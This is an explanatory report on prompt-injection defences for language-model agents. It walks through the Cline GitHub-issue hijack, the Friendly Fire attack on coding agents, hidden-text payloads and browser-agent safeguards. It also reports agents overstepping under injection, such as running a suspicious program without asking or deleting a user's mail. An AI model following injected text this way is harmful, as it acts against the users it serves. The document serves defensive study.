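Combining detectors helps when they catch different attacks. To see whether they do, Pfister and colleagues took the last message from each session at the C levels, removed those that the short instruction alone could stop, and sent the rest to all three C defences. Only 14.5% of these attacks were caught by every detector, while 87% were caught by at least one. Some of the remaining 13% came from players who had given up, so not all of them revealed the password.

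A developer who blocks a message when any of the three detectors flags it therefore stops 87% of these attacks but lets only 62% of the borderline prompts through. Blocking a message only when all three flag it lets 99% of the borderline prompts through but stops about 15% of the attacks. By the formula, blocking when any detector flags a message is better until λ reaches about 0.66.

Pfister and colleagues tried all 256 ways to turn three yes-or-no verdicts into one decision. At λ = 0.75, the best rule scored 0.85, compared with 0.78 for requiring agreement and 0.68 for blocking whenever any detector flagged a message. The best rule let a message through when only the keyword check had flagged it. With so many candidate rules and only 60 borderline prompts, some of the improvement is probably luck, but it is sensible to ignore the detector with the most false alarms unless another detector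 flags the same message.

### Ending the session at the third flag

The third measure uses the attacker's failed attempts, which often look suspicious even when the successful message does not. Pfister and colleagues selected successful sessions in which no detector caught the final message, and ran all the earlier messages through the detectors. In 75% of these sessions, the combined defence would have flagged at least three messages before the attacker succeeded. A service that ended the session at the third flag would have stopped those attackers without improving its detectors.

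A small example shows why the effect is so large. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of extracting the secret, a 90% chance of drawing a flag and a 9% chance of failing unnoticed. With unlimited retries, the attacker succeeds sooner or later, after 100 messages on average. With a threshold of three, the attacker gets only three or four messages. Of the messages that either succeed or draw a flag, 90 in 91 draw a flag, and the attacker loses if the first three all do. The chance of success is therefore

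1 − (90/91)³ ≈ 3.3%.

The benefit of blocking depends on how many failed attempts the detectors flag. If they flag 30% of messages instead of 90%, the attacker can send about ten messages before being blocked and has a 9.4% chance of success. If they flag only 5%, the chance is 42%.

The 75% figure probably overstates the protection, because players faced no penalty for a flagged message and so had no reason to be careful. Pfister and colleagues applied the blocking rule afterwards, by replaying the old sessions. The players had adapted their attacks to the original defences but not to this rule, so the replay was a static test of it, and static tests have repeatedly made defences look stronger than they are. The study did not include a live contest in which the third flag ended the game, which would show how much of the benefit remains when players face the rule.

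A threshold also changes what a false positive means. Without one, a wrongly flagged user loses one answer and can rephrase the question. With one, each mistake brings the user closer to losing the service. If every harmless message has the same independent probability p of drawing a flag, the probability that a user who sends L messages stays below a threshold of three is

(1 − p)^L + Lp(1 − p)^(L−1) + [L(L − 1)/2]p²(1 − p)^(L−2).

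The three terms are the probabilities of zero, one and two flags. Pfister and colleagues use the general version of this formula, averaged over sessions of different lengths. The table shows the chance that a harmless user reaches the third flag. The first row uses the maximum false-positive rate that Check Point advertises for Lakera's product. The other two rows use the GPT-4 results for level D.

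| Harmless messages flagged | After 20 messages | After 100 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (advertised limit) | under 0.1% | 1.4% | 19% |
| 1.9% (ordinary prompts) | 0.6% | 30% | 93% |
| 26.3% (borderline prompts) | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The threshold works well for a short session of ordinary questions. At the 1.9% rate, about a third of users who send 20 messages will have at least one blocked, but fewer than one in 100 will have the session blocked. Over months of use, the same rule would lock out nearly everyone. An operator therefore has to let old flags expire or count them as a proportion of all messages, and either choice gives a patient attacker more attempts.

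The averages also don't show which users are blocked. Real flags are not independent, because a person who teaches computer security will keep asking about the same subject and triggering the same detector. Such users may reach the threshold within one afternoon, while most people never get close to it. The study's standard for usefulness is also lenient. In the threshold tests, the study counts a session as completed if it has fewer flags than the threshold, so a user with two refused questions counts as fully served.

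The best threshold depends on the weight given to these losses. Pfister and colleagues found that it was two with borderline prompts and λ = 0.4. Lakera's *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a blog post about the study, gives four suspicious prompts as an example of a limit that improves security without much loss of usability. The choice matters to users because, at the 1.9% rate, lowering the threshold from three to two raises the chance of a lockout within 20 messages from 0.6% to 5.5%.

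### Account blocking in practice

Commercial services already count violations over periods longer than a single session. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests receives errors and a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Anthropic bases its warnings to business customers on violations across the customer's entire account.

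Such a count can lead a provider to block many people for what one of them did. OpenAI therefore lets a customer attach a stable identifier to each of its own users' requests, so that OpenAI can block one user and keep serving the rest. Lakera offers its customers a similar option for spotting suspicious users. The identifiers reduce the number of people a block affects, but they don't help a person whom the system has wrongly flagged. According to its documentation, OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier that it has blocked for a high-confidence violation.

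The rules for cybersecurity are milder. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a seven-day loss of access that users can appeal before it ends, and acknowledges that the system may flag legitimate security research. A researcher blocked by mistake can therefore lose up to a week of work. A real attacker can also try again after the block ends, but in the example above, each new set of three flags gives the attacker only a 3.3% chance of success and adds a week's delay.

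All these measures depend on reliably linking requests to one identity. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that without such links, none of ten defences could stop attacks while keeping wrongful blocking acceptably low.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. This covers bans for all reasons, including breaches unrelated to jailbreaks. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans is probably higher than 0.4%, because some wrongly banned users will have opened an account with a competitor instead of appealing. It is probably lower than 11%, because users who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. Reviewers had to examine more than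 nine appeals for each ban they reversed.

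## Coding agents hijacked through text they were asked to read

Blocking accounts works against attackers who send their own messages to a model. In a prompt injection, the victim's software sends the attacker's text, so any violation may count against the victim's account. Coding agents are particularly exposed because they read bug reports and documentation written by strangers and can usually run commands on the computer they work on.

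### An issue title at Cline

Chen and colleagues begin their paper on SecPO with an incident at Cline, which makes an open-source AI coding tool and has reported five million installations. A coding agent read the title of a GitHub issue and ran an attacker's code. GitHub hosts software projects, and anyone with a free account can file an issue, which is a bug report or request. The main accounts of the incident are Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and *Clinejection* (2026) by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw.

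In December 2025 Cline set up an agent to sort and respond to new issues. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and received each issue's title as part of its prompt. It could read and edit files, search the web and run any command on its temporary machine. That machine had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared stored files with another automated process, which published a test version of Cline every night and held the credentials for doing so. Someone who controlled the agent could steal those credentials by tampering with the shared files. The credentials gave the same access as those for ordinary releases, so the thief could have published an update to all of Cline's users.

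Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. By then someone else had found the method. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used an AI agent to help reconstruct what happened. Khan had tested his method on a public copy of Cline's project, where an unknown person probably saw the tests. That person then filed an issue on the real project with a title copied from Khan's tests. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he did no overt testing on Cline's own project.

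| Date | Event | Days since Khan's report |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline switches on the agent | – |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw | 0 |
| 28 January | An unknown person files the malicious issue | 27 |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes | 39 |
| 17 February | An intruder publishes an altered release; Cline replaces it about eight hours later | 47 |

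Cline began replacing its credentials on 9 February, but staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool, and left the exposed one working. The management page they checked showed no active tokens. The next day an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced them all. On 17 February an intruder used the remaining token to publish a version of the tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent.

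StepSecurity, a security company, flagged the release after 14 minutes, but it stayed available for nearly eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which takes its headline from another site, equates downloads with machines. Automated build systems also download packages, sometimes repeatedly, so the number of people affected is unknown and probably lower than 4,000.

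Cline rates the effect on users as low because OpenClaw is not malware. Bargury rightly objects to this rating, since the intruder could have used the same token to publish malware. He thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter, because the account that filed the issue had also probed a test project another company had set up for bug hunters.

Nobody has publicly identified this person, so the link between the January issue and the February release is an inference, though a strong one. Khan found signs of tampering in Cline's nightly runs from 31 January onwards, and the anonymous message about working credentials was accurate about npm.

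### The attacker's effort and Cline's burden

The attacker needed a free GitHub account and a method that Khan had already worked out. The account copied Cline's project and closed the malicious issue only 17 minutes later. It kept filing test issues for about three more days, and obtaining the credentials must have taken further work. Khan suspects that the attacker also used a tool that Khan had published. As with a public jailbreak, most of the skill came from the person who discovered the technique.

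Cline had far more to do. Staff removed the agent, which Cline had introduced to save its maintainers work. They also replaced credentials for three registries and audited every release from the previous seven weeks. After the intruder used the surviving token, staff extended the audit by eight days. They compared each npm package file by file with the source code, matched the other releases to authorised publishing runs, and traced every change in the main source code to a team member or a reviewed contribution. Cline then changed its publishing system so that there is no long-lived npm token to steal, and began working with outside firms to audit its release process. It has not published how many hours or how much money this work took.

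Most of this burden was avoidable, because the malicious issue arrived 27 days after Khan's first report and removing the agent took half an hour once Cline acted.

One of the failures was in the model, Claude Opus 4.5, which ran Khan's code every time in his tests on the copied project. A model trained to resist injections would probably have run it less often, but an attacker can file many issues, so even a low success rate might have been enough.

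The agent's permissions mattered more. Sorting bug reports does not require running arbitrary commands, and Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and a few necessary GitHub commands. With those limits, a hijacked agent might have mislabelled an issue or posted a misleading reply, but it could not have run the attacker's code. Cline now accepts this, describing the original setup in its post-mortem as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It plans to give any future agent of this kind read-only access and no command line.

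The remaining failures had nothing to do with AI. Cline let an exposed process share files with a sensitive one, used test credentials that could publish real releases, left a security report unanswered and deleted the wrong token. Correcting any one of these would probably have prevented the altered release.

### Friendly Fire

Unlike Cline's agent, an agent that tests software for security flaws often needs a command line. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf demonstrated an attack on such agents called Friendly Fire, which they describe in the AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026). The attack worked against Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex when a user asked them to test someone else's code for security problems.

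The researchers altered a copy of geopy, a public Python library for looking up map coordinates. They added a malicious program that looked harmless and documentation that made running it seem like a normal part of the review. The agents read the documentation, inspected the program, classified it as safe and ran it without asking the user. A criminal who tampered with a widely used library could reach many companies this way, including those that use an agent to check each update for tampering.

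Both agents were in modes that let them approve most of their own commands. A classifier assesses the commands and asks for a person's approval only when it rates one as risky. The companies present these modes as safer than no checks and more practical than asking a person about every step. The Hacker News (2026) noted in its coverage of the attack that users had to switch the modes on. That is less reassuring now, because Anthropic has made its version the default on three Claude Code plans, according to a company post that Chen and colleagues cite.

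Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it then worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An attacker may therefore not need to know which agent will read the code. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files were not part of the official library, or Opus 4.8 reported that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both models still ran the program. A defence that only tests whether a model can spot something odd would have missed this failure.

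The AI Now Institute reports that the attack succeeded numerous times but gives no success rate, so the number of attempts an attacker would need is unknown. The researchers stopped once their program had run and did not try to take over the machine or reach other machines. Claude Code resists cruder attempts. When the maintainer of jqwik, a software-testing tool, planted an instruction for coding agents to delete code, Claude Code detected it and stopped, but other agents did not.

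AI Now concludes in its policy brief that better models cannot remove the flaw. One attack on four models is weak evidence for such a general claim, and SecPO's training cut successful injections about ninefold on AgentDojo. But the attacks that still work on the SecPO model present an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task, and Friendly Fire closely resembles them. Chen and colleagues expect future attackers to supply false information instead of instructions, for example a false bug report that leads an agent to install the attacker's software as a fix. Training a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text would not be enough to stop this, because the text may not contain instructions. According to The Hacker News, the security company Tenet has already hijacked coding agents through fake bug reports, succeeding 85% of the time.

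Patching individual attack routes has not been enough either. Anthropic had issued three fixes in six months for attacks through configuration files, but Friendly Fire bypassed them with an ordinary documentation file. A defender has two main options apart from having ordinary code decide what an agent may run.

One defence is to have a person approve every command. Someone must then be present for the whole task, which removes much of the reason for using an agent. People who approve one harmless command after another also tend to stop reading them, and a reviewer without security training might not recognise a dangerous command even after reading it.

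The other option is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what its programs can reach. AI Now considers sandboxes insufficient and points to two flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox that were disclosed in 2026. But Friendly Fire did not include a sandbox escape, so it provides no direct evidence on this point. An attacker who hijacks a sandboxed agent must still escape the sandbox to reach anything outside it, and there is less to steal inside if it contains no credentials. For security reviews of unfamiliar code, a sandbox looks like the better option because it limits the damage without requiring someone to watch every step.

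AI Now's own advice is stricter. It recommends that no agent read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, and that organisations not use agents for cyber defence at all. The demonstration alone does not justify the second recommendation, because it does not measure how many flaws such agents find and repair. It does show that attackers can target AI defenders, whose job includes reading files an attacker may have written.

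Milanov and Khlaaf told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack, although it falls outside the companies' disclosure policies. ITPro asked both companies for comment for its July news report, *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*, but had received no response by publication. The Hacker News found no reports of criminals using the attack. It also found no patch, which is consistent with AI Now's view that the weakness comes from the agents' design and not from a particular version.

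### Criminal use in 2026

Most evidence of prompt injection by criminals consists of discovered text that was written to manipulate an AI system. A scan of web pages can count such texts but cannot show whether any agent obeyed them.

Google searched for known injection patterns in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A great many of the early matches were false positives, often from research papers and articles about prompt injection. A filter that relied on the same patterns would repeatedly interrupt an agent doing ordinary security research. Kovacs reports that Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove the false positives. The remaining matches included pranks, attempts to influence search rankings, text meant to keep AI agents away, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks.

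A few of the texts tried to make an AI system send out private data. Google saw few advanced attacks, and its researchers, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, infer that attackers had not yet used published research at scale.

Security companies have found more specific attempts at fraud. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Proofpoint, another security company, reports that Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, found a scam page with text intended to make an AI advertisement checker approve it. These findings show what criminals want agents to do, but they do not establish that any agent made a payment or approved an advertisement.

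A third company, Forcepoint, found ten injection texts on live websites. One of its researchers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, says the risk grows with the agent's privileges, from low for an agent that can only summarise pages to high for one that can send e-mail, run commands or make payments. The Cline attack supports this, since the same malicious title would have done little harm if the agent had no access to a command line.

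Criminals have also begun to sell tools for these attacks. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that sellers offer them by subscription. Later coverage, such as *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), draws on the same Proofpoint research, so it is not independent confirmation. Proofpoint describes the methods as "still experimental". The advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but sellers have an incentive to exaggerate how well their tools work.

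Web scans also miss attacks that arrive by other routes. Google left social media for a separate study, and a public web archive does not contain private e-mails. Such an archive would probably have missed the attack on Cline too, because the malicious issue title was visible for about five minutes before the attacker changed it. Bargury recovered the deleted issue from a separate archive of GitHub activity.

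## Layered protections in AI web browsers

A browser agent can encounter injected text on any page it opens, including in product reviews, advertisements and shared documents. The user may have no way of noticing the text, as in Anthropic's example of an e-mail that hides instructions in white text that the agent still processes. A hijacked browser agent can also do more damage than most agents, because its normal work includes opening web addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files.

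A hijacked agent can do more harm when the user is logged in to other sites. Browsers normally prevent code on one site from reading what the user has open on another, so a malicious recipe page cannot read the user's email. An agent that reads and types into both pages bypasses this separation. If the recipe page hijacks the agent, it can copy a message from the mailbox into a form on the attacker's site, even though neither the mail service nor the browser has a conventional security flaw.

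OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer agents of this kind. They all train their models to resist prompt injection and have the agent ask the user before certain actions. They differ mainly in which other protections they add and in how much they publish about the results.

### An automated attacker for Atlas

OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, in October 2025. Users posted working attacks almost immediately. Fortune (2025) described one that used buttons with hidden actions to copy text to the clipboard. The agent only had to click a button, which browser agents do routinely.

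OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that looks for attacks before outsiders find them. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for injections that work. Before settling on an attack, the model can try it in a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent on the malicious text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model then revises the text and tries again. OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's reasoning, so an outside attacker learns less from each failure.

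The attacks it found could steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In OpenAI's example, the attacker has put a malicious e-mail in the user's inbox. When the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the e-mail and instead sends a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive.

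OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks, focusing on those that still worked, and had released it to all Atlas users by late December 2025. The company also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's input. If criminals start using a new technique, OpenAI can have the system imitate it and then train the agent on the resulting attacks.

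This will probably help, since SecPO's similar training made an open model much harder to hijack. But OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the Atlas update, so outsiders can't tell how much harder the agent became to attack. How much repeated repairs can improve security also depends on how many undiscovered weaknesses remain.

OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", compares it to the scams that target people online, and aims to make attacks steadily more difficult and costly. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that outside experts regard the risk as "a feature not a bug". That seems right, since an agent is useful largely because it can act on what it reads. Browser agents may still be usable, just as people still shop online despite unsolved fraud because it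 fails often enough and costs them little enough when it succeeds. Judging how close browser agents are to that point requires measuring how often attacks succeed and how much harm they do.

### What Anthropic's percentages count

Anthropic first released its browser agent, an extension called Claude for Chrome, as a limited pilot. In one early test, a fake e-mail contained an instruction to delete all the user's messages "for security reasons", and the agent did so without asking. According to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, safeguards lowered the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. For attacks specific to browsers, such as malicious text in hidden form fields, the safeguards lowered the rate from 35.7% to zero.

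In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all subscribers on its Max plan and published a new test. An automated attacker combined injection techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The old safeguards in the table are the ones used in the pilot.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
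| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards work at runtime. Classifiers scan all untrusted text and images that reach the model, and when they detect an injection, the system changes how the model responds. These safeguards cut the attack success rate by at least 80% on every model, while moving from Sonnet 4.5 to the more resistant Opus 4.5, without safeguards, cut it by 42%. The pilot's safeguards did much less and made almost no difference on Opus 4.5, so having a classifier is little assurance by itself. Anthropic did not publish how often the improved classifiers flag harmless pages, so their burden on users is unknown.

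The percentages are shares of individual attacks, which makes them look more reassuring than they are. Each is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attacks, so the 1.4% rate for Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards means about 31 to 45 attacks succeeded. If the attacker used all 100 attempts every time, there were only about 22 to 32 environments. The successful attacks could all have happened in one environment or reached every environment at least once. The published rate would be the same, but the second case would be far worse for users. Anthropic says that a rate of about 1% is still a meaningful risk.

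Results from 2026 look much better. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic reports that the largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection, including in browsers. According to The Decoder, the card's main browser result is that attacks succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. The card lists this among its tests against adaptive attackers. If the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will encounter, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They aren't a random sample, and a better attacker might succeed in some of the same 129.

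The 1.4% for Opus 4.5 and the zero for Opus 5 are not comparable, because the first is a share of attacks and the second is a result over scenarios. Neither is comparable with the 11.2% from the pilot. Like-for-like comparisons do suggest that newer models resist injection better. In a test by the security company Gray Swan that was not limited to browsers, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its newer Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark.

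Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares Anthropic's models with one of OpenAI's. Anthropic paid another firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack coding agents that had a plain connection to a browser. The testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 or two other Claude models in auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action. The attacks hijacked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 5.83% of attempts with a similar automatic reviewer and in 19.03% without one.

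The reviewer therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. A reviewer would have had almost nothing to stop on the Claude models, where attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time without auto mode or other added safeguards. That would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models.

This test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, so it compares models rather than the products people use. The testers had also refined their attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7, so this was a static test for the models in the comparison.

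The Decoder contrasts the Opus 5 result with OpenAI's remark that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The two are compatible, because a company that finds no working attack in its own test this year hasn't shown that none exists. Anthropic still tells users that letting Claude act on websites "carries inherent risks", and that prompt injection is the biggest.

### Chrome's limits on what the agent can reach

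Google's design puts more emphasis on restricting an agent that has already been manipulated. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) assumes that the planning model, which reads pages and selects the next action, is inherently vulnerable. Google trains this model on known attacks and uses Spotlighting to mark untrusted text, but it also adds checks outside the model that are not directly exposed to that text.

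One of these is the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that judges whether each action the planner proposes serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but never the page itself, so it cannot read instructions on the page. If it rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planner, which tries something else. After repeated rejections, the planner can hand control back to the user.

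A weakness of this design is that the critic doesn't see the page and so has less information than the planner. It can detect that sending an e-mail has nothing to do with buying a shirt, but it can't check whether the planner picked a particular shirt for a good reason. An attacker might also influence the description indirectly, by getting the planner to propose something that sounds relevant. Parker claims only that the web cannot poison the critic directly.

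The other main restriction is on websites. For each task, a gating function decides which sites are relevant, again without reading untrusted content. The agent may only read sites on one list, but may both read and act on sites on a second list, for instance by clicking and typing. Content from any other site never reaches the model, even when it appears as an advertisement inside a permitted page. A version of the critic must approve any new site before the planner can visit it.

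A web address can carry stolen data, because whoever runs the site can read the full address a browser requests. Chrome therefore checks addresses that the model has written and allows only known, public ones. This check is ordinary code, so text on a page cannot override it.

Google's December 2025 product included only part of this design. The version that Parker describes as implemented tracked only the sites where the agent could act, and the separate limit on reading was still a plan. Parker explains that Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tightening them. That is sensible, since a gating function that is too strict would keep the agent from comparing prices at a shop it had not identified in advance.

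Chrome also runs a classifier on every page the agent reads, and Google tests the whole system with automatically generated malicious sites. The tests prioritize advertisements and social media posts, where an attacker can reach many users with one injection, and attacks that could do lasting harm, such as those involving payments. Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for a serious breach. The design could plausibly limit the damage from attacks nobody has thought of yet, but Google has not published the measurements needed to test this. Parker reports neither attack success rates nor how often the critic or the gating function stops something the user wanted.

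### One T-shirt order

Parker's example is an agent that shops for a T-shirt. Suppose a user asks for a plain black one for under $25, from a shop where the user has an account and a saved card. Suppose also that somebody has hidden instructions for AI agents in a customer review on the product page. The table shows how the layers could respond. All three companies use a trained model and a confirmation step.

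| Layer | Information available to it | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Page classifier (Anthropic, Chrome) | The text of the review | Wording that resembles an injection |
| Trained model (all three) | The user's request and the page together | Instructions it recognises as not the user's |
| Site limits (Chrome) | The task and the sites involved | Contact with an unrelated site |
| Critic (Chrome) | The user's goal and the proposed action | An action that does not fit the goal |
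| Confirmation (all three) | Whatever the user checks before paying | A wrong item, price or delivery address |

How well these layers protect the user depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose the review tells the agent to open an outside URL that contains the user's home address. In Chrome, this should fail even if the classifier misses the review and the model is completely fooled, because the site is unrelated to the task and the URL is not a known public one. Users of Anthropic's pilot could get some of the same protection by restricting the agent to particular sites. OpenAI's post describes no equivalent list for Atlas, which would depend on the trained model, on monitoring, and on whether the agent asked the user first.

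If the review instead contains an instruction to add a $200 gift card to the order, the site limits don't help, because the same shop sells the gift card. The critic should reject the addition because the user asked for a shirt. If the critic approves it, the user can still notice that a $25 order now costs $225.

A change of delivery address is harder to catch because filling in an address is a normal part of buying something, and the critic can recognise the wrong one only if it has the user's home address. Once the model and the classifier have failed, the user is probably the last real protection.

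A dishonest seller might write text meant only to make the agent choose the seller's own shirt. The shirt is black and costs $24, and every step in buying it fits the request, so there is nothing for the site limits or the critic to block. The user has no reason to object either, because they see what they asked for. Only the classifier and the model's training could prevent this. Each buyer loses little, but the seller needs to write the text only once to influence every agent that reads it. In the browsing tests on GPT-5.5, attacks that only had to influence the agent's answer were also the more successful kind.

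In OpenAI's logged-out mode, the agent instead works without access to the user's accounts. It could still find the shirt, but it could not see the order history or use the saved card. The user would have to log in and pay, which would take a minute or so. The mode prevents most of the serious harm without having to detect any attack, but the agent cannot do tasks that require an account, such as answering e-mail.

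### Confirmation by habit

All three designs leave some of the work to the user. In Chrome, the T-shirt order could require two confirmations, one before the browser signs in with a saved password and one before payment. Chrome also asks before the agent opens a banking or medical site, which it identifies from a fixed list. Anthropic's pilot kept the agent off financial sites, which spared users a decision but ruled out any task involving a bank. Atlas has a Watch Mode for sensitive sites, which Fortune describes as a way to keep users aware and in control while the agent works.

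OpenAI also advises people to check each confirmation carefully and to avoid broad requests, such as reviewing their e-mail and doing whatever is needed. This advice is sound because a narrow request makes it harder for hidden text to redirect the agent, but much of the reason people want an agent is to hand over vague, tedious jobs.

The best evidence on whether people read confirmations comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approving without reading "approval fatigue". Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most of the commands are presumably harmless and a careful reader would approve them too.

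Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did equally well however long the session had lasted.

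The testers would have added little to the classifier's protection. They caught six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, which suggests that the commands it missed were also harder for people to catch. Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers as if they were independent would therefore overstate their combined protection.

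Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake. People may check a request to spend their own money more carefully than a line of code in somebody else's project. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is very large, and habit would explain the decline over a session.

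Confirmation prompts can also lead people to turn them off entirely. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the program to stop asking about certain commands. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work.

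Asking the user can still be useful. Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to understand, and the same is true of payment pages that show a price and an address. Chrome is therefore more likely to hold people's attention by stopping at sign-in and payment than by asking before every click.

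In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans. In Claude Code, a classifier handles routine actions, and the program returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

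## Letting ordinary code approve an agent's actions

Chrome's critic and Claude Code's auto mode both use a language model to judge an agent's next action. These models sometimes make mistakes, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes having ordinary code make the decision instead.

The paper's system, CaMeL, plans the whole task from the user's request before any model reads untrusted text. While the plan runs, ordinary code tracks where each value came from and uses this to permit or refuse each action.

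### One e-mail task through CaMeL

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, follows a short request through the system. The user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest e-mail and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. A planning model, which sees the request but none of the user's mail, turns it into a program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program has three steps:

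1. Fetch the latest e-mail.
2. Have a separate reading model extract Bob's address from it.
3. Send the reminder to that address.

An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the e-mail and labels it as untrusted. The reading model then receives the e-mail, but it has no tools and can only return something in the form of an e-mail address. Because the address came from the e-mail, the interpreter labels it as untrusted too. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks that the recipient's address is trusted under the user's policies. If it is, the interpreter sends the reminder. If not, it prompts the user for a decision.

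Suppose the latest e-mail came from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox. The program has no step that forwards mail, and the planning model cannot add one because it never receives the instruction. A cleverer attacker might get the reading model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. This would have worked against the two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023 and that CaMeL extends. In CaMeL, the false address still carries its label, so the interpreter stops and asks the user about the unrecognized address.

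*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the protection more exactly. The agent's tool calls can only follow a program fixed by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a branch. Separate rules cover the data passed to each tool. For example, a rule can forbid sending private information to someone without permission to read it.

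Somebody has to write and maintain those rules, a burden the CaMeL paper acknowledges. It also notes the risk that users who get too many approval requests will start agreeing to everything. Testers in Anthropic's coding study approved most of the dangerous commands, so asking the user about an unfamiliar address is weaker protection than having the interpreter refuse the action.

### What the fixed plan costs

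The revised CaMeL paper reports that the system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) repeats the first version's figure of 67%. These results came from large commercial models. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, think many of the failures arose because CaMeL treats all untrusted data as equally risky. They propose a simple check for reading public data, a quick confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and the full rules for sending mail or money.

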